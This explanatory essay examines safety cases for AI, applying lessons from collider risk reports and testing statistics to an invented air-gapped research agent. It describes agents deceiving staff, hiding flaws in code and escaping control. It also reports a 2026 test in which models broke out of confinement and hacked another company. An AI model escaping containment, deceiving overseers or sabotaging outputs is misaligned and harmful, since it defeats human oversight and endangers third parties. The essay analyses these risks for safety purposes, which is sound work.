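# Can a single safeguard remove AI risk, and how should uncertain catastrophe bear on continuing research?

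## What is claimed when someone says a safeguard removes the danger?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause harm and how people might prevent it. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent such harm. Some safeguards are part of the AI system, such as training that makes a chatbot refuse requests for weapon designs. Others surround the system, such as a computer with no internet connection, a monitor that flags odd behaviour, or an off switch. Still others are laws or company rules.

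People who build or study AI sometimes present a single safeguard as the answer to AI risk. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed guardrails hardwired into a system's design, and the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed mathematical proofs of safety. Other people see no danger that needs a safeguard. Yoshua Bengio replies in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that with stakes this high, anyone who concludes there is nothing to worry about needs very strong evidence, and that the arguments he hears often fall far short of it.

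How strong the evidence must be depends on what the person is claiming, and "it can do no harm" leaves most of that open. What they are claiming also matters because, if some risk remains with the safeguard in place (the residual risk), someone has to decide whether research should continue anyway.

### The kinds of harm

In an accident, an AI system fails at its job, for example by giving a patient the wrong dose or deleting a database it was supposed to tidy. In a loss of control, the system pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and they cannot stop or correct it. In misuse, a person uses the system for a crime or an attack, which requires no fault in the system. Damage to institutions can build up from ordinary, lawful use, as when many firms replace staff at once, or when one company or government gains power that nobody can check.

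The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups the risks a little differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions cover both unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks, which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* describes as "broader societal harms" from widespread use, include effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

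A safeguard usually addresses one or two of these. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps prevent misuse but does little about a model that has stopped following its developers' wishes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that misuse depends on the protections developers add and how they test them, while loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Bengio argues that even if researchers knew how to control a superintelligent system, the world would still lack institutions to stop people from using it against other people. Conversely, he argues, if countries and companies cooperated perfectly, they could avoid every experiment with a real chance of producing an uncontrolled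 system, and solving the control problem would no longer be an absolute necessity.

Even whole national strategies leave some risks unresolved. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate four strategies on the risk of loss of control, misuse, war and lock-in (the permanent entrenchment of a bad regime or bad values), and none is rated low on all four. They give their preferred strategy, a worldwide stop to frontier development, a middling rating on lock-in. They rate a race by the US government to build advanced AI first as low on misuse and high on the other three. These ratings are judgments, not measurements, by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for such a stop. Still, it would be odd if a single safeguard did better than an entire national strategy.

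### One claim, taken apart

Suppose a laboratory has built a research agent, an AI system that reads papers, plans experiments, and writes and runs code with little supervision. The agent runs on a computer cluster with no internet connection, and the laboratory's director announces that the agent therefore can't do any harm outside the laboratory.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power spell out such an announcement in a safety case. This is a developer's structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment", in the standard definition given in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). To put the announcement in this form, the director would have to specify six things.

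- Which system? The agent consists of a trained model plus its tools. Developers discover much of what a modern model can do only after training it, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out, and its risks shift with further training, new software around it or a new setting. If the laboratory retrains the agent in March, a claim from January concerns a different system.
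- Which harm? "Harm outside" could mean a hacked company, a leaked medical file or an epidemic. Evidence about one may be worthless for another.
- Which route? The director has named the network and nothing else.
- Which setting? Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, count who can reach a model, and in what ways, among the key facts about its setting. Six trusted employees make one setting. Forty visiting researchers with memory sticks make another, on the same cluster.
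- For how long? In the sketch of a safety case that Buhl and colleagues offer, the developer allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and tooling, plus a limited amount of extra training. Beyond that allowance the developer must write a new case.
- Who keeps the safeguard in place? Somebody has to leave the cable unplugged when a deadline is near and a competitor has pulled ahead. The pressure is real: Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, recounts how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

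### From a blocked route to no danger

The director's sentence turns on the word "so". To see how much that word carries, count every possible harmful event once, under the route by which it reached the outside world. The total chance of harm is then a sum:

P(harm) = P(network) + P(staff) + P(output) + P(theft) + P(routes nobody listed)

"Staff" stands for an employee whom the agent persuades or deceives into acting for it. "Output" stands for results that leave the building in the normal course of work, such as code, designs or a recipe for a molecule. "Theft" means someone steals the model and runs it elsewhere. Cutting the network connection removes only the first term.

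Some invented numbers help here. Say that without any safeguard the chance of serious outside harm is 1 in 1,000 a year, and that nine tenths of it runs through the network. A perfect block brings the chance down to 1 in 10,000. That is a tenfold gain, well worth having, and it isn't zero. Now suppose the block has a 2% chance of containing a gap that the agent can use. The network term comes back as 0.0009 × 0.02 = 0.000018, and the total is about 1.2 in 10,000. Almost all the remaining risk now lies in the other routes, so further work on the firewall would buy very little. (The 2% is also generous, because it treats gaps as a matter of luck. A capable agent that searches for gaps will find more of them.)

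"No danger" follows only if several conditions all hold. The list of routes must be complete, and every route other than the network must carry no risk. The block must have no gaps, now or later, and the agent must remain the one that the laboratory examined. Blocking the network must also not push traffic onto another route. Staff who can't send files over a network will carry them out by hand, and probably check them less.

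The director's inference would nearly work if "harm outside" meant only that the agent attacks other computers directly from this cluster, since most of the other routes would then no longer count. The problem is treating a narrow, defensible claim about attack traffic as a broad claim about harm.

### Two ways for the claim to fail

The safeguard may never have been in place. ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which two OpenAI models escaped the closed environment meant to hold them, got online and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts code that developers share. OpenAI had designed the environment to be isolated and believed it was, but the models could get out. The company paused its testing while it strengthened the confinement, which is the right kind of remedy for this failure.

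A safeguard can also hold while harm arrives by another route. In the invented laboratory, the agent writes a useful piece of software with a hidden flaw. A researcher checks it briefly, likes it and installs it at a hospital. Nothing crosses the network boundary, so the boundary would pass daily inspections, and a stronger firewall would make no difference.

A safeguard can fail to block the route it covers, or harm can arrive by a route it doesn't cover. Testers can find the first failure in advance by attacking the safeguard, but they can find the second only by searching for other routes. Ideally, people who did not design the safeguard would do that search, which has no natural end point.

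### Absolute, conditional and bounded claims

The director claimed that the risk is zero, without stating any conditions or leaving any doubt. The laboratory could not establish this by observation, because the evidence would have to cover every version of the agent and every route, including those nobody has thought of. Amodei makes a weaker claim, even though he has commercial reasons to reassure the public. He writes that people can never reduce risks "to precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them "very small".

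A conditional claim is easier to support. "If this cluster has no outside link, the agent cannot send attack traffic from it" could well be true. It needs evidence that the conclusion follows from the condition, and separate evidence that the condition currently holds on the actual machines. People tend to give only the first kind and assume that the condition holds. OpenAI's July test went wrong because the condition did not hold.

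Someone who makes a bounded claim puts a figure on the chance that a particular system will cause a specific harm in a given setting and period. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a developer who must show that a system has less than a 10⁻⁷ chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths, or less than one such event in ten million years of operation. The developer would need an estimate for each route to such an event, data behind each estimate, and some allowance for the possibility that the whole analysis is mistaken. Buhl and colleagues offer the example as a sketch and do not say that anyone could meet this standard today. They also put the burden of proof on the developer, with the working assumption that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise.

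Much of what companies publish fits none of these types well. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its own models go off the rails from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Anthropic thereby acknowledges that some risk remains and that its estimate has risen, but without a number nobody can check the rating against events. Amodei's "very small" has the same weakness. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this claim more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social effects.

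Saying that disaster is certain is also an absolute claim. A critic who says that the laboratory's agent is bound to escape and do terrible damage must show that every barrier will fail, that every escape leads to damage and that nobody will step in. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come close to this when they claim that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. Barnett and Scher, from the same institute, write instead of a "high likelihood" of catastrophe, which is a weaker claim and easier to defend. A false assurance of safety may do far more harm than a false alarm, which is a good reason to act cautiously but is not evidence that disaster is certain.

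### Halt, pause and pacing

If the director could prove zero risk, there would be no safety reason to discuss stopping the research. If some risk remains, for example 1 in 10,000 a year, the laboratory has to weigh it against the benefits of the research and what rivals will do in the meantime. The safety claim cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. People also use the names for the available options loosely.

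A halt has no planned end. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that some writers think nobody should ever develop certain levels of AI capability. A treaty based on this view would contain no condition for lifting the ban.

A pause ends on a date or when a condition is met. The 2023 open letter called for a pause when it asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute statement that demands a "prohibition" on superintelligence also calls for a pause in this sense, because the prohibition could be lifted once there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. Barnett and Scher's "Halt" is a pause as well, since it would last until the field has "justified confidence" that work can resume safely, which they think might take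 decades.

Pacing slows development without stopping it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it "does not mean halting model training"; companies would take the time they need to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support work on the tools that pacing would require. Harsh Shivam stresses in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that this statement is not a call for a pause. A cap on the computing power used to train a model also counts as pacing. Finke expects that AI would keep improving under such a cap, through better data and algorithms.

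All of this concerns building more powerful systems. Rodriguez observes that companies could stop doing that tomorrow and people could keep using today's chatbots exactly as they do now. A proposal in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* would enforce this distinction through hardware, by ending production of chips that can train new frontier models and allowing chips that only run approved ones.

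Readers also cannot tell from a measure's name how much delay it brings. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, while smaller experiments continued. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses his group's model of AI progress to estimate that this pause of one activity at one company delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. Amodei also suggests a pacing rule that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Lifland's group's model estimates that this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates are highly uncertain, but the gap between them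 is wide.

For the invented laboratory, a halt would close the project for good. A pause might last until an outside team has spent three months looking for routes the director missed. Pacing would let the agent keep working but make each new version wait before helping to design its successor. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development as a whole is neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt at an international deal, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, much longer than the US lead over China.

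## How sure can an argument for safety make us?

A bounded claim puts a figure on a risk, but the reasoning behind that figure may be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how much this matters when the figure is tiny. The paper appeared when some people feared that a new particle accelerator near Geneva, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), would destroy the Earth, but its method works just as well for assessing the risk from a computer with no internet connection.

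### What one in a billion leaves out

Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument in a safety report is sound. The report's authors calculate P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if their argument is sound. Whoever decides whether to go ahead needs P(X), the chance of catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound. Probability theory connects the two:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

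The second half of the sum covers the case where the argument fails, and the people making the argument can't fully estimate it themselves. They can add a backup in case one step is wrong, but any allowance they make for error is part of an argument that could also be wrong.

In the example that Ord and colleagues give, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader allows only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed. The reader also thinks catastrophe unlikely even if there is a flaw, again 1 in 1,000. Then

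P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed rather than sound.

Authors who call a catastrophe impossible are claiming that P(X|A) = 0, meaning that it can't happen if everything they believe is right. The first term is then zero, but the second is unchanged, so the risk in this example is still one in a million.

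Allowing for the chance that a safety argument is wrong matters only when the estimated risk is very small and the stakes are very high. It might raise a 10% risk to 10.001%, a negligible change. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, while the same chance of a house fire does not.

Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is an optimistic guess for the chance that an argument is flawed. Biomedical journals retract about 6 papers in 100,000, but they cite a statistical model in which the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even with patients' lives at stake. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. These are only rough proxies for the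 error rate in safety reports, since many errors don't change a paper's conclusion and physicists may be more careful than average. But these figures give no reason to think that anyone writes arguments with a failure rate near one in a billion.

### Theory, model and calculation

An argument can fail in its theory (the general science), its model (the simplified picture of this particular case) or its calculation. With T, M and C for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, Ord and colleagues write:

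P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

They ask for theories and models that are adequate rather than true, because a false theory can still be good enough for its purpose. Newton's mechanics can predict an asteroid's path but not the behavior of an electron in an atom. The probabilities that the theory, model and arithmetic are sound multiply, so small doubts about each can produce a larger doubt about the whole argument. For example, someone who is 99% confident in the theory, 95% in the model and 99% in the arithmetic (invented figures) should be about 93% confident in the argument, which leaves about a 7% chance that it fails.

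NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was wrong because his theory left out the heat supplied by radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about.

*Probing the Improbable* gives Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, as an example of a failure of the model. The designers were some of the best physicists in the world, working in a hard science on something they knew to be dangerous. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model of the explosion left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing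 boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The director of the invented laboratory made a similar mistake by using a model that left out staff, output and theft. The theory is also a weak point, because AI research has nothing as well established as Newtonian mechanics that engineers could use to predict how a trained model will behave in a new setting.

### A collider's safety report, and its errors

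The best-documented tests of this reasoning come from particle physics. In 1999 the Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. One fear was that the collisions could produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing "strange" quarks. If a strangelet were stable enough and had a negative charge, it might pull in ordinary nuclei, convert them into more strange matter and grow until it consumed the planet.

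In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which the laboratory commissioned, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered such disasters "firmly excluded" by well-established physics. A disaster would require several unlikely things to be true at once, and theory counted against each. The review also offered evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon in similar collisions for billions of years without destroying it.

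Before RHIC opened, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) identified a flaw in the Moon argument in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* A strangelet from a cosmic-ray impact would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up before it could settle, whereas the beams in a collider meet head-on and might leave a strangelet almost at rest. So they looked at rarer events, in which two cosmic rays meet nearly head-on in space. Any slow strangelet from such a collision would drift in the galaxy's magnetic field, end up in a newly forming star and eventually destroy it in something like a supernova. Astronomers see too few supernovae for this to happen often, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare. From this they put the risk below about 2 in a billion per year of running, a limit they called "fool-proof".

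Jaffe and colleagues also report that the limit fails if a strangelet lives long enough to do harm on Earth but decays before it can reach a star. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the argument. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing, more than a million times the risk it was supposed to establish.

The physicists also misread their own results. Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But their limit on the risk was 2 in a billion per year, which multiplies out to 1 over 500 million years, so it was compatible with the Earth's near-certain destruction within that time. Kent (2003) pointed this out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. He also found that the first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance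 of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After he complained, the reviewers removed such language and declined to judge what level of risk was acceptable. By Kent's account, the US government had authorised the experiments based partly on the original version, and he knew of no attempt to get that approval again.

### The trouble with having survived

Five years after RHIC began running, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) identified a more basic flaw in the earlier safety arguments. They relied on the fact that the Earth, the Moon and the stars still existed. But nobody can observe that their own planet was destroyed. Even if catastrophes destroyed most planets, any remaining observers would live on a planet that had survived, and would see the same clean record that we do.

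The flaw weakens some arguments more than others. If Mars had turned into strange matter, people on Earth could see it, so the survival of other planets is real evidence, unless the destruction of one would also have destroyed the Earth. The flaw most weakens arguments about vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which nobody would see coming because it would spread at the speed of light. The Brookhaven reviewers had put the chance that RHIC would set it off below 2 in 10³⁶, because about 10⁴⁷ comparable natural collisions had happened without any such result in the part of the universe that could have affected the Earth. But observers anywhere would find no such result in their own past, however likely the collisions were to cause one.

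Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a repair, arguing that if catastrophes were frequent, most civilisations would have arisen earlier than ours, on planets that formed earlier. The Earth formed rather late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, so natural catastrophes that sterilise a planet should happen no more than about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven analysis suggested that nature triggers the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator does, so the yearly risk from accelerators should be below one in a trillion.

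In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent disputed the repair. If catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting a given time doesn't depend on when it formed, so we can't infer the rate from the Earth's late formation. The repair works only if catastrophes also stop planets from forming, and Kent thought most of the proposed disasters wouldn't do this. He added that sufficiently cautious assumptions reduce the factor of 1,000 to 10.

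These errors did not make RHIC more dangerous, but they bear on P(not A). Able physicists working on a matter of public concern made at least four mistakes or disputed steps in about six years, mostly in arguments they presented as conclusive.

### Three layers for black holes

For the LHC, the main worry was microscopic black holes. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) found that these black holes "present no conceivable danger". They calculate that cosmic rays have already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth. But as at RHIC, a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast, while one made by the collider might be slow enough to stay in the Earth. The reviewers therefore built a layered argument.

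- Any microscopic black hole should decay almost at once. Physicists expect black holes to lose energy through Hawking radiation, and a black hole made from two colliding particles should be able to fall apart into the same kinds of particle.
- Suppose it doesn't decay. Most such black holes would carry an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped billions of charged ones over their lifetimes, with no visible effect. To be dangerous only at a collider, a black hole would have to lose its charge and yet not decay. That is hard to arrange, since physicists explain both processes by very similar principles.
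- Suppose it is stable and neutral anyway. Either it would grow so slowly that the Earth would last for billions of years, or it would grow fast enough that cosmic rays would long ago have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast one.

The physicists Giddings and Mangano did the calculations for the last layer in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). They list exceptions, including that the neutron-star evidence would fail if the highest-energy cosmic rays were mostly heavy nuclei and high-energy neutrinos were either absent or behaved oddly.

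Ord and colleagues consider this a good model because each layer applies if the one before it fails. The RHIC argument was a chain in which each extra step added another chance of error, whereas an extra layer can only help. How much it helps depends on whether one mistake could defeat several layers. The people behind the layers, at least, were not independent, since Mangano wrote both the astrophysical paper and, with four others, the official review that relies on it.

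*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis, argues that because the RHIC papers contained conceptual errors, we must take seriously the possibility of undiscovered errors in Giddings and Mangano's work. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) puts the chance that the LHC assessment is wrong at something like one in 10 or one in 100, and treats this as most of the "ceiling" on the total risk. That ceiling is correct but very high. It would equal the actual risk only if every flawed argument meant certain destruction, and the 2017 paper accepts that a flawed assessment would not make the LHC dangerous.

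### The formula applied to AI

The figures from here on are illustrations. Suppose the invented laboratory's engineers replace the director's announcement with a full analysis and put the chance that their research agent causes a catastrophe at one in a million. An outside reader gives their argument a 10% chance of failure and thinks that, if it fails, the chance of catastrophe is 1%. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

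So the risk is about one in 1,000. If the engineers spend another year improving the safeguard and cut their own figure to one in a billion, the total barely changes. If instead an outside team checks the reasoning and the chance that it fails drops from 10% to 1%, the total falls to about one in 10,000. Reducing the 1% chance of catastrophe if the reasoning fails by the same factor would help as much, and using a less capable agent, or one with less access, might lower it.

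In Buhl and colleagues' example, the target is a yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10 million. If a failed safety argument would leave a 1% chance of catastrophe, the argument must have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing to meet that target. It's hard to think of any argument about AI that justifies that much confidence.

The same formula applies to a claim of doom. Suppose a critic argues that a planned system has a 99% chance of causing catastrophe. A reader thinks the argument 60% likely to be sound and would put the chance at 10% otherwise:

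P(X) = 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.634

The estimate has fallen from near-certainty to about 63%. Another reader, who thinks the argument is only 20% likely to be sound and puts the risk at 1% if it is unsound, arrives at about 21%. The possibility that an argument is unsound pulls both very high and very low estimates towards the middle, but the practical effect differs. A risk cut from 99% to 21% is still alarming, whereas an assurance that goes from one in a million to one in 1,000 may no longer be good enough.

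### Zero and one

Statistics has an older form of this advice, which is to give no claim about the world a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken. Bayes' theorem, the standard method for revising a belief on new evidence, multiplies the starting probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a probability that starts at zero stays there. A director who gave the agent's escape zero probability would have to keep it at zero even while reading messages the agent had sent from outside.

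Yudkowsky (2008), in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, reaches a similar conclusion by rewriting probabilities as odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 99% is 99 to 1, and 99.9999% is 999,999 to 1. Certainty corresponds to infinite odds, which no finite amount of evidence can reach. He wants to apply this even to logical truths, such as that 53 is a prime number. Some readers object that probability theory cannot work without a 0 for contradictions and a 1 for the full set of possibilities. Cromwell's rule avoids this objection by exempting logical truths, but it still covers the claim that an AI system will do no harm in a real building, because that claim is not a logical truth.

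Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, separates the confidence a model produces from the confidence a person should have after seeing it. If an election model gave the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, Alexander would be much less confident than the model, because bugs and confused modellers are far more common than one in a billion. His extreme example is a creationist's calculation that the odds of a living cell arising by chance are 1 in 10 to the power 4,478,296. He says the arithmetic may well be right, but the creationist left out the chance that the calculation has nothing to do with how life began.

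### Doubting the doubt

If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, an error in its argument probably means that the true risk is higher, because there is almost no room below that figure. Ord and colleagues argue that practically any value of P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, will be higher. For middling probabilities, an error could just as easily mean that the risk is lower. Alexander adds that it took a strong argument to move someone to such an extreme figure, so a flaw in that argument moves them back towards their earlier estimate. He makes an exception for lotteries. Bob's chance in a draw with a billion players really is about one in a billion, and a mistake about how the lottery works gives no more reason to favour Bob than anyone else.

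The doubt never goes away, because every new argument for safety could also be flawed. Ord and colleagues answer that it can still shrink. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of failure and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. They recommend independent recalculation, a "red team" whose job is to argue for danger, and checking whether the same model correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. Independence is hard to achieve, though. Kent observes that the reassuring theory about strangelets and the evidence from the Moon were not independent, because physicists needed some of the theory to interpret the evidence.

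*Probing the Improbable* argues that this reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that a falling pencil won't somehow end the world. No plausible mechanism connects the two, so holding the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel. That reply works for pencils, but physicists had at least described how a strangelet might consume the Earth, and AI researchers have described how a capable system might escape control. In these cases, we would need a separate argument that the risks cancel. What counts as a plausible mechanism is a matter of judgment, though, and Jaffe and colleagues had a point when they complained that no limit on risk is possible if a critic may assume arbitrarily bad physics.

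Ord and colleagues admit that their method applies to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take a report's one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that their corrected figure of one in a million is right. The average is about one in 10 million, so even someone who is 90% sure the method is mistaken should put the risk at about a hundred times the report's figure.

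### Where could P(X|not A) come from?

The weakest part of these calculations is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that hardly anyone has an idea what value to give it for the LHC, so they could only work backwards from a limit. Suppose society would accept an LHC that carried no more than 1,000 expected deaths among the 6.5 billion people then alive, and that only one such safety argument in 10,000 is seriously flawed. The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a chance that low without a reason.

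One natural starting point, which Alexander uses, is what a person would have believed without the argument. On this view, an argument that someone trusts at 99% can lower their estimate of the risk by a factor of 100 at most, however small the probability in its conclusion. A person who started at 1 in 10,000 would end at about one in a million.

When one argument for safety fails, it also matters which others still hold. Kent (2000) noted in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that his objections to the evidence from the Moon and the stars left the theoretical arguments untouched. To cause a disaster, strangelets would still have had to exist, carry the wrong charge, form in the collider and survive. If each of these four conditions had an independent 1 in 10 chance of being met, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000. So a person could have seriously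 doubted the safety report and still thought the collider very unlikely to do harm.

Both sources are less helpful for AI. People's starting estimates differ widely, and many dispute how many unlikely things would have to go wrong together. Lesser failures offer some evidence. OpenAI mistakenly believed that its July 2026 test environment was isolated, and the result was a break-in at another company. That is one outcome of a failed safety argument, from one generation of models, and a more capable system might do worse. If the argument has a 10% chance of failing, a reader who puts P(X|not A) at one in 100,000 gets a total risk of about two in a million, while a reader who puts it at 10% gets one in 100. Two readers who agree on the laboratory's entire analysis could therefore reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of 5,000.

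A made-up number can't show that something is safe, however precise it is. According to a story Kent retells, Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, said he would have stopped the first bomb test if the calculated chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that it was slightly less. The surviving analysis of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere contains no such calculation. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested decades later that Compton made the figure up.

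### What the LHC's safe running shows

The LHC began colliding protons in 2009 and has not destroyed the Earth. That is evidence against the view that destruction was likely, but it barely helps us choose between a risk of zero and a risk of one in a million, because survival was almost certain either way. A decade or two without apparent harm also can't rule out a slower disaster, such as the strangelet Dar and colleagues considered, which would take up to a billion years to destroy the Earth.

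Safety records are also subject to survivorship bias. If a hundred civilisations each switched on a machine with an even chance of destroying its planet, about fifty would survive, and the physicists in each could point to a perfect safety record.

A good outcome doesn't show that the safety argument was sound. RHIC ran for five years on a flawed argument and did no damage. Ord and colleagues held that the published report was not enough to justify running the LHC. They did not predict a disaster, so the LHC's years of operation since then have not tested their claim.

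Collider physicists had a kind of evidence that AI developers lack, because collisions roughly like those in their experiments had been happening in nature for billions of years, on bodies that people could observe from a distance. Tegmark and Bostrom say explicitly that their limits don't cover disasters that become possible only once someone has developed a technology, such as engineered microbes or nanotechnology. Advanced AI is also such a technology. Its developers have to get their evidence from the systems themselves, mostly by testing them.

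## How much can testing show?

Suppose the invented laboratory gives its research agent 1,000 tasks and the agent does no harm in any of them. This record supports a limited claim about the agent's safety, though a weaker one than most people would guess. It doesn't support the director's preferred announcement that the agent is safe.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the agent does harm on any one task. Assume that p is the same for every task and that no result affects another. The chance of n clean tasks in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how high p could plausibly be, set this chance at 5% and solve:

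(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If p were higher than 3/n, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record, so statisticians take 3/n as the upper limit on p with 95% confidence. They call this the rule of three.

The director's 1,000 clean tasks therefore support the claim that the agent does harm in fewer than 3 in 1,000 tasks. Supporting a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tasks, and a rate below one in a million takes about three million. With one failure, the one-in-10,000 claim needs about 47,000 tasks instead of 30,000. These figures assume 95% confidence, which is a modest standard. If twenty laboratories each ran 30,000 tasks on an agent that really did harm once in 10,000 tasks, about one of them would see no failures.

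A developer can easily test a model on three million short questions. But if each task takes an agent a week, one copy would need about 575 years to complete 30,000 tasks. Showing that a system meets Buhl and colleagues' example target of 1 in 10 million a year would take about 30 million years of operation without a failure, or 30,000 years with a thousand copies running.

### An even chance of as much again

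A Bayesian calculation makes the same evidence look weaker still. Start with a uniform prior, meaning that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next one is also clean is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To get the chance of n more clean trials, multiply the chances for each in turn:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × 2n/(2n + 1) = (n + 1)/(2n + 1)

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. After 1,000 clean tasks, the chance that the next 1,000 are also clean is 1,001/2,001, so the director should expect about an even chance that the agent does harm somewhere in them. This is compatible with the rule of three, because a harm rate below 3 in 1,000 could still be 1 in 1,000. An agent that does harm once in 1,000 tasks on average has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests.

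Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive the matching result for software that runs continuously. An observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees the software run for some period without failing should give it an even chance of lasting that long again. Regulators wanted some aircraft equipment to fail less than once in a billion hours. This observer would have to watch the software run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion.

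An engineer may have good reasons to expect far fewer failures than a uniform prior implies, since that prior treats a 90% failure rate as no less likely than a 1% rate. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but they calculate that someone who wants to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the software will probably last a million hours must essentially have believed that before the test. The confidence then comes from the earlier reasons, which are as open to argument failure as any others.

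They apply the same formula to a developer's track record. If all nine products made with a method have succeeded, the tenth has a 10/11 chance of succeeding and about a 9% chance of failing. Even that estimate assumes the tenth product resembles the other nine.

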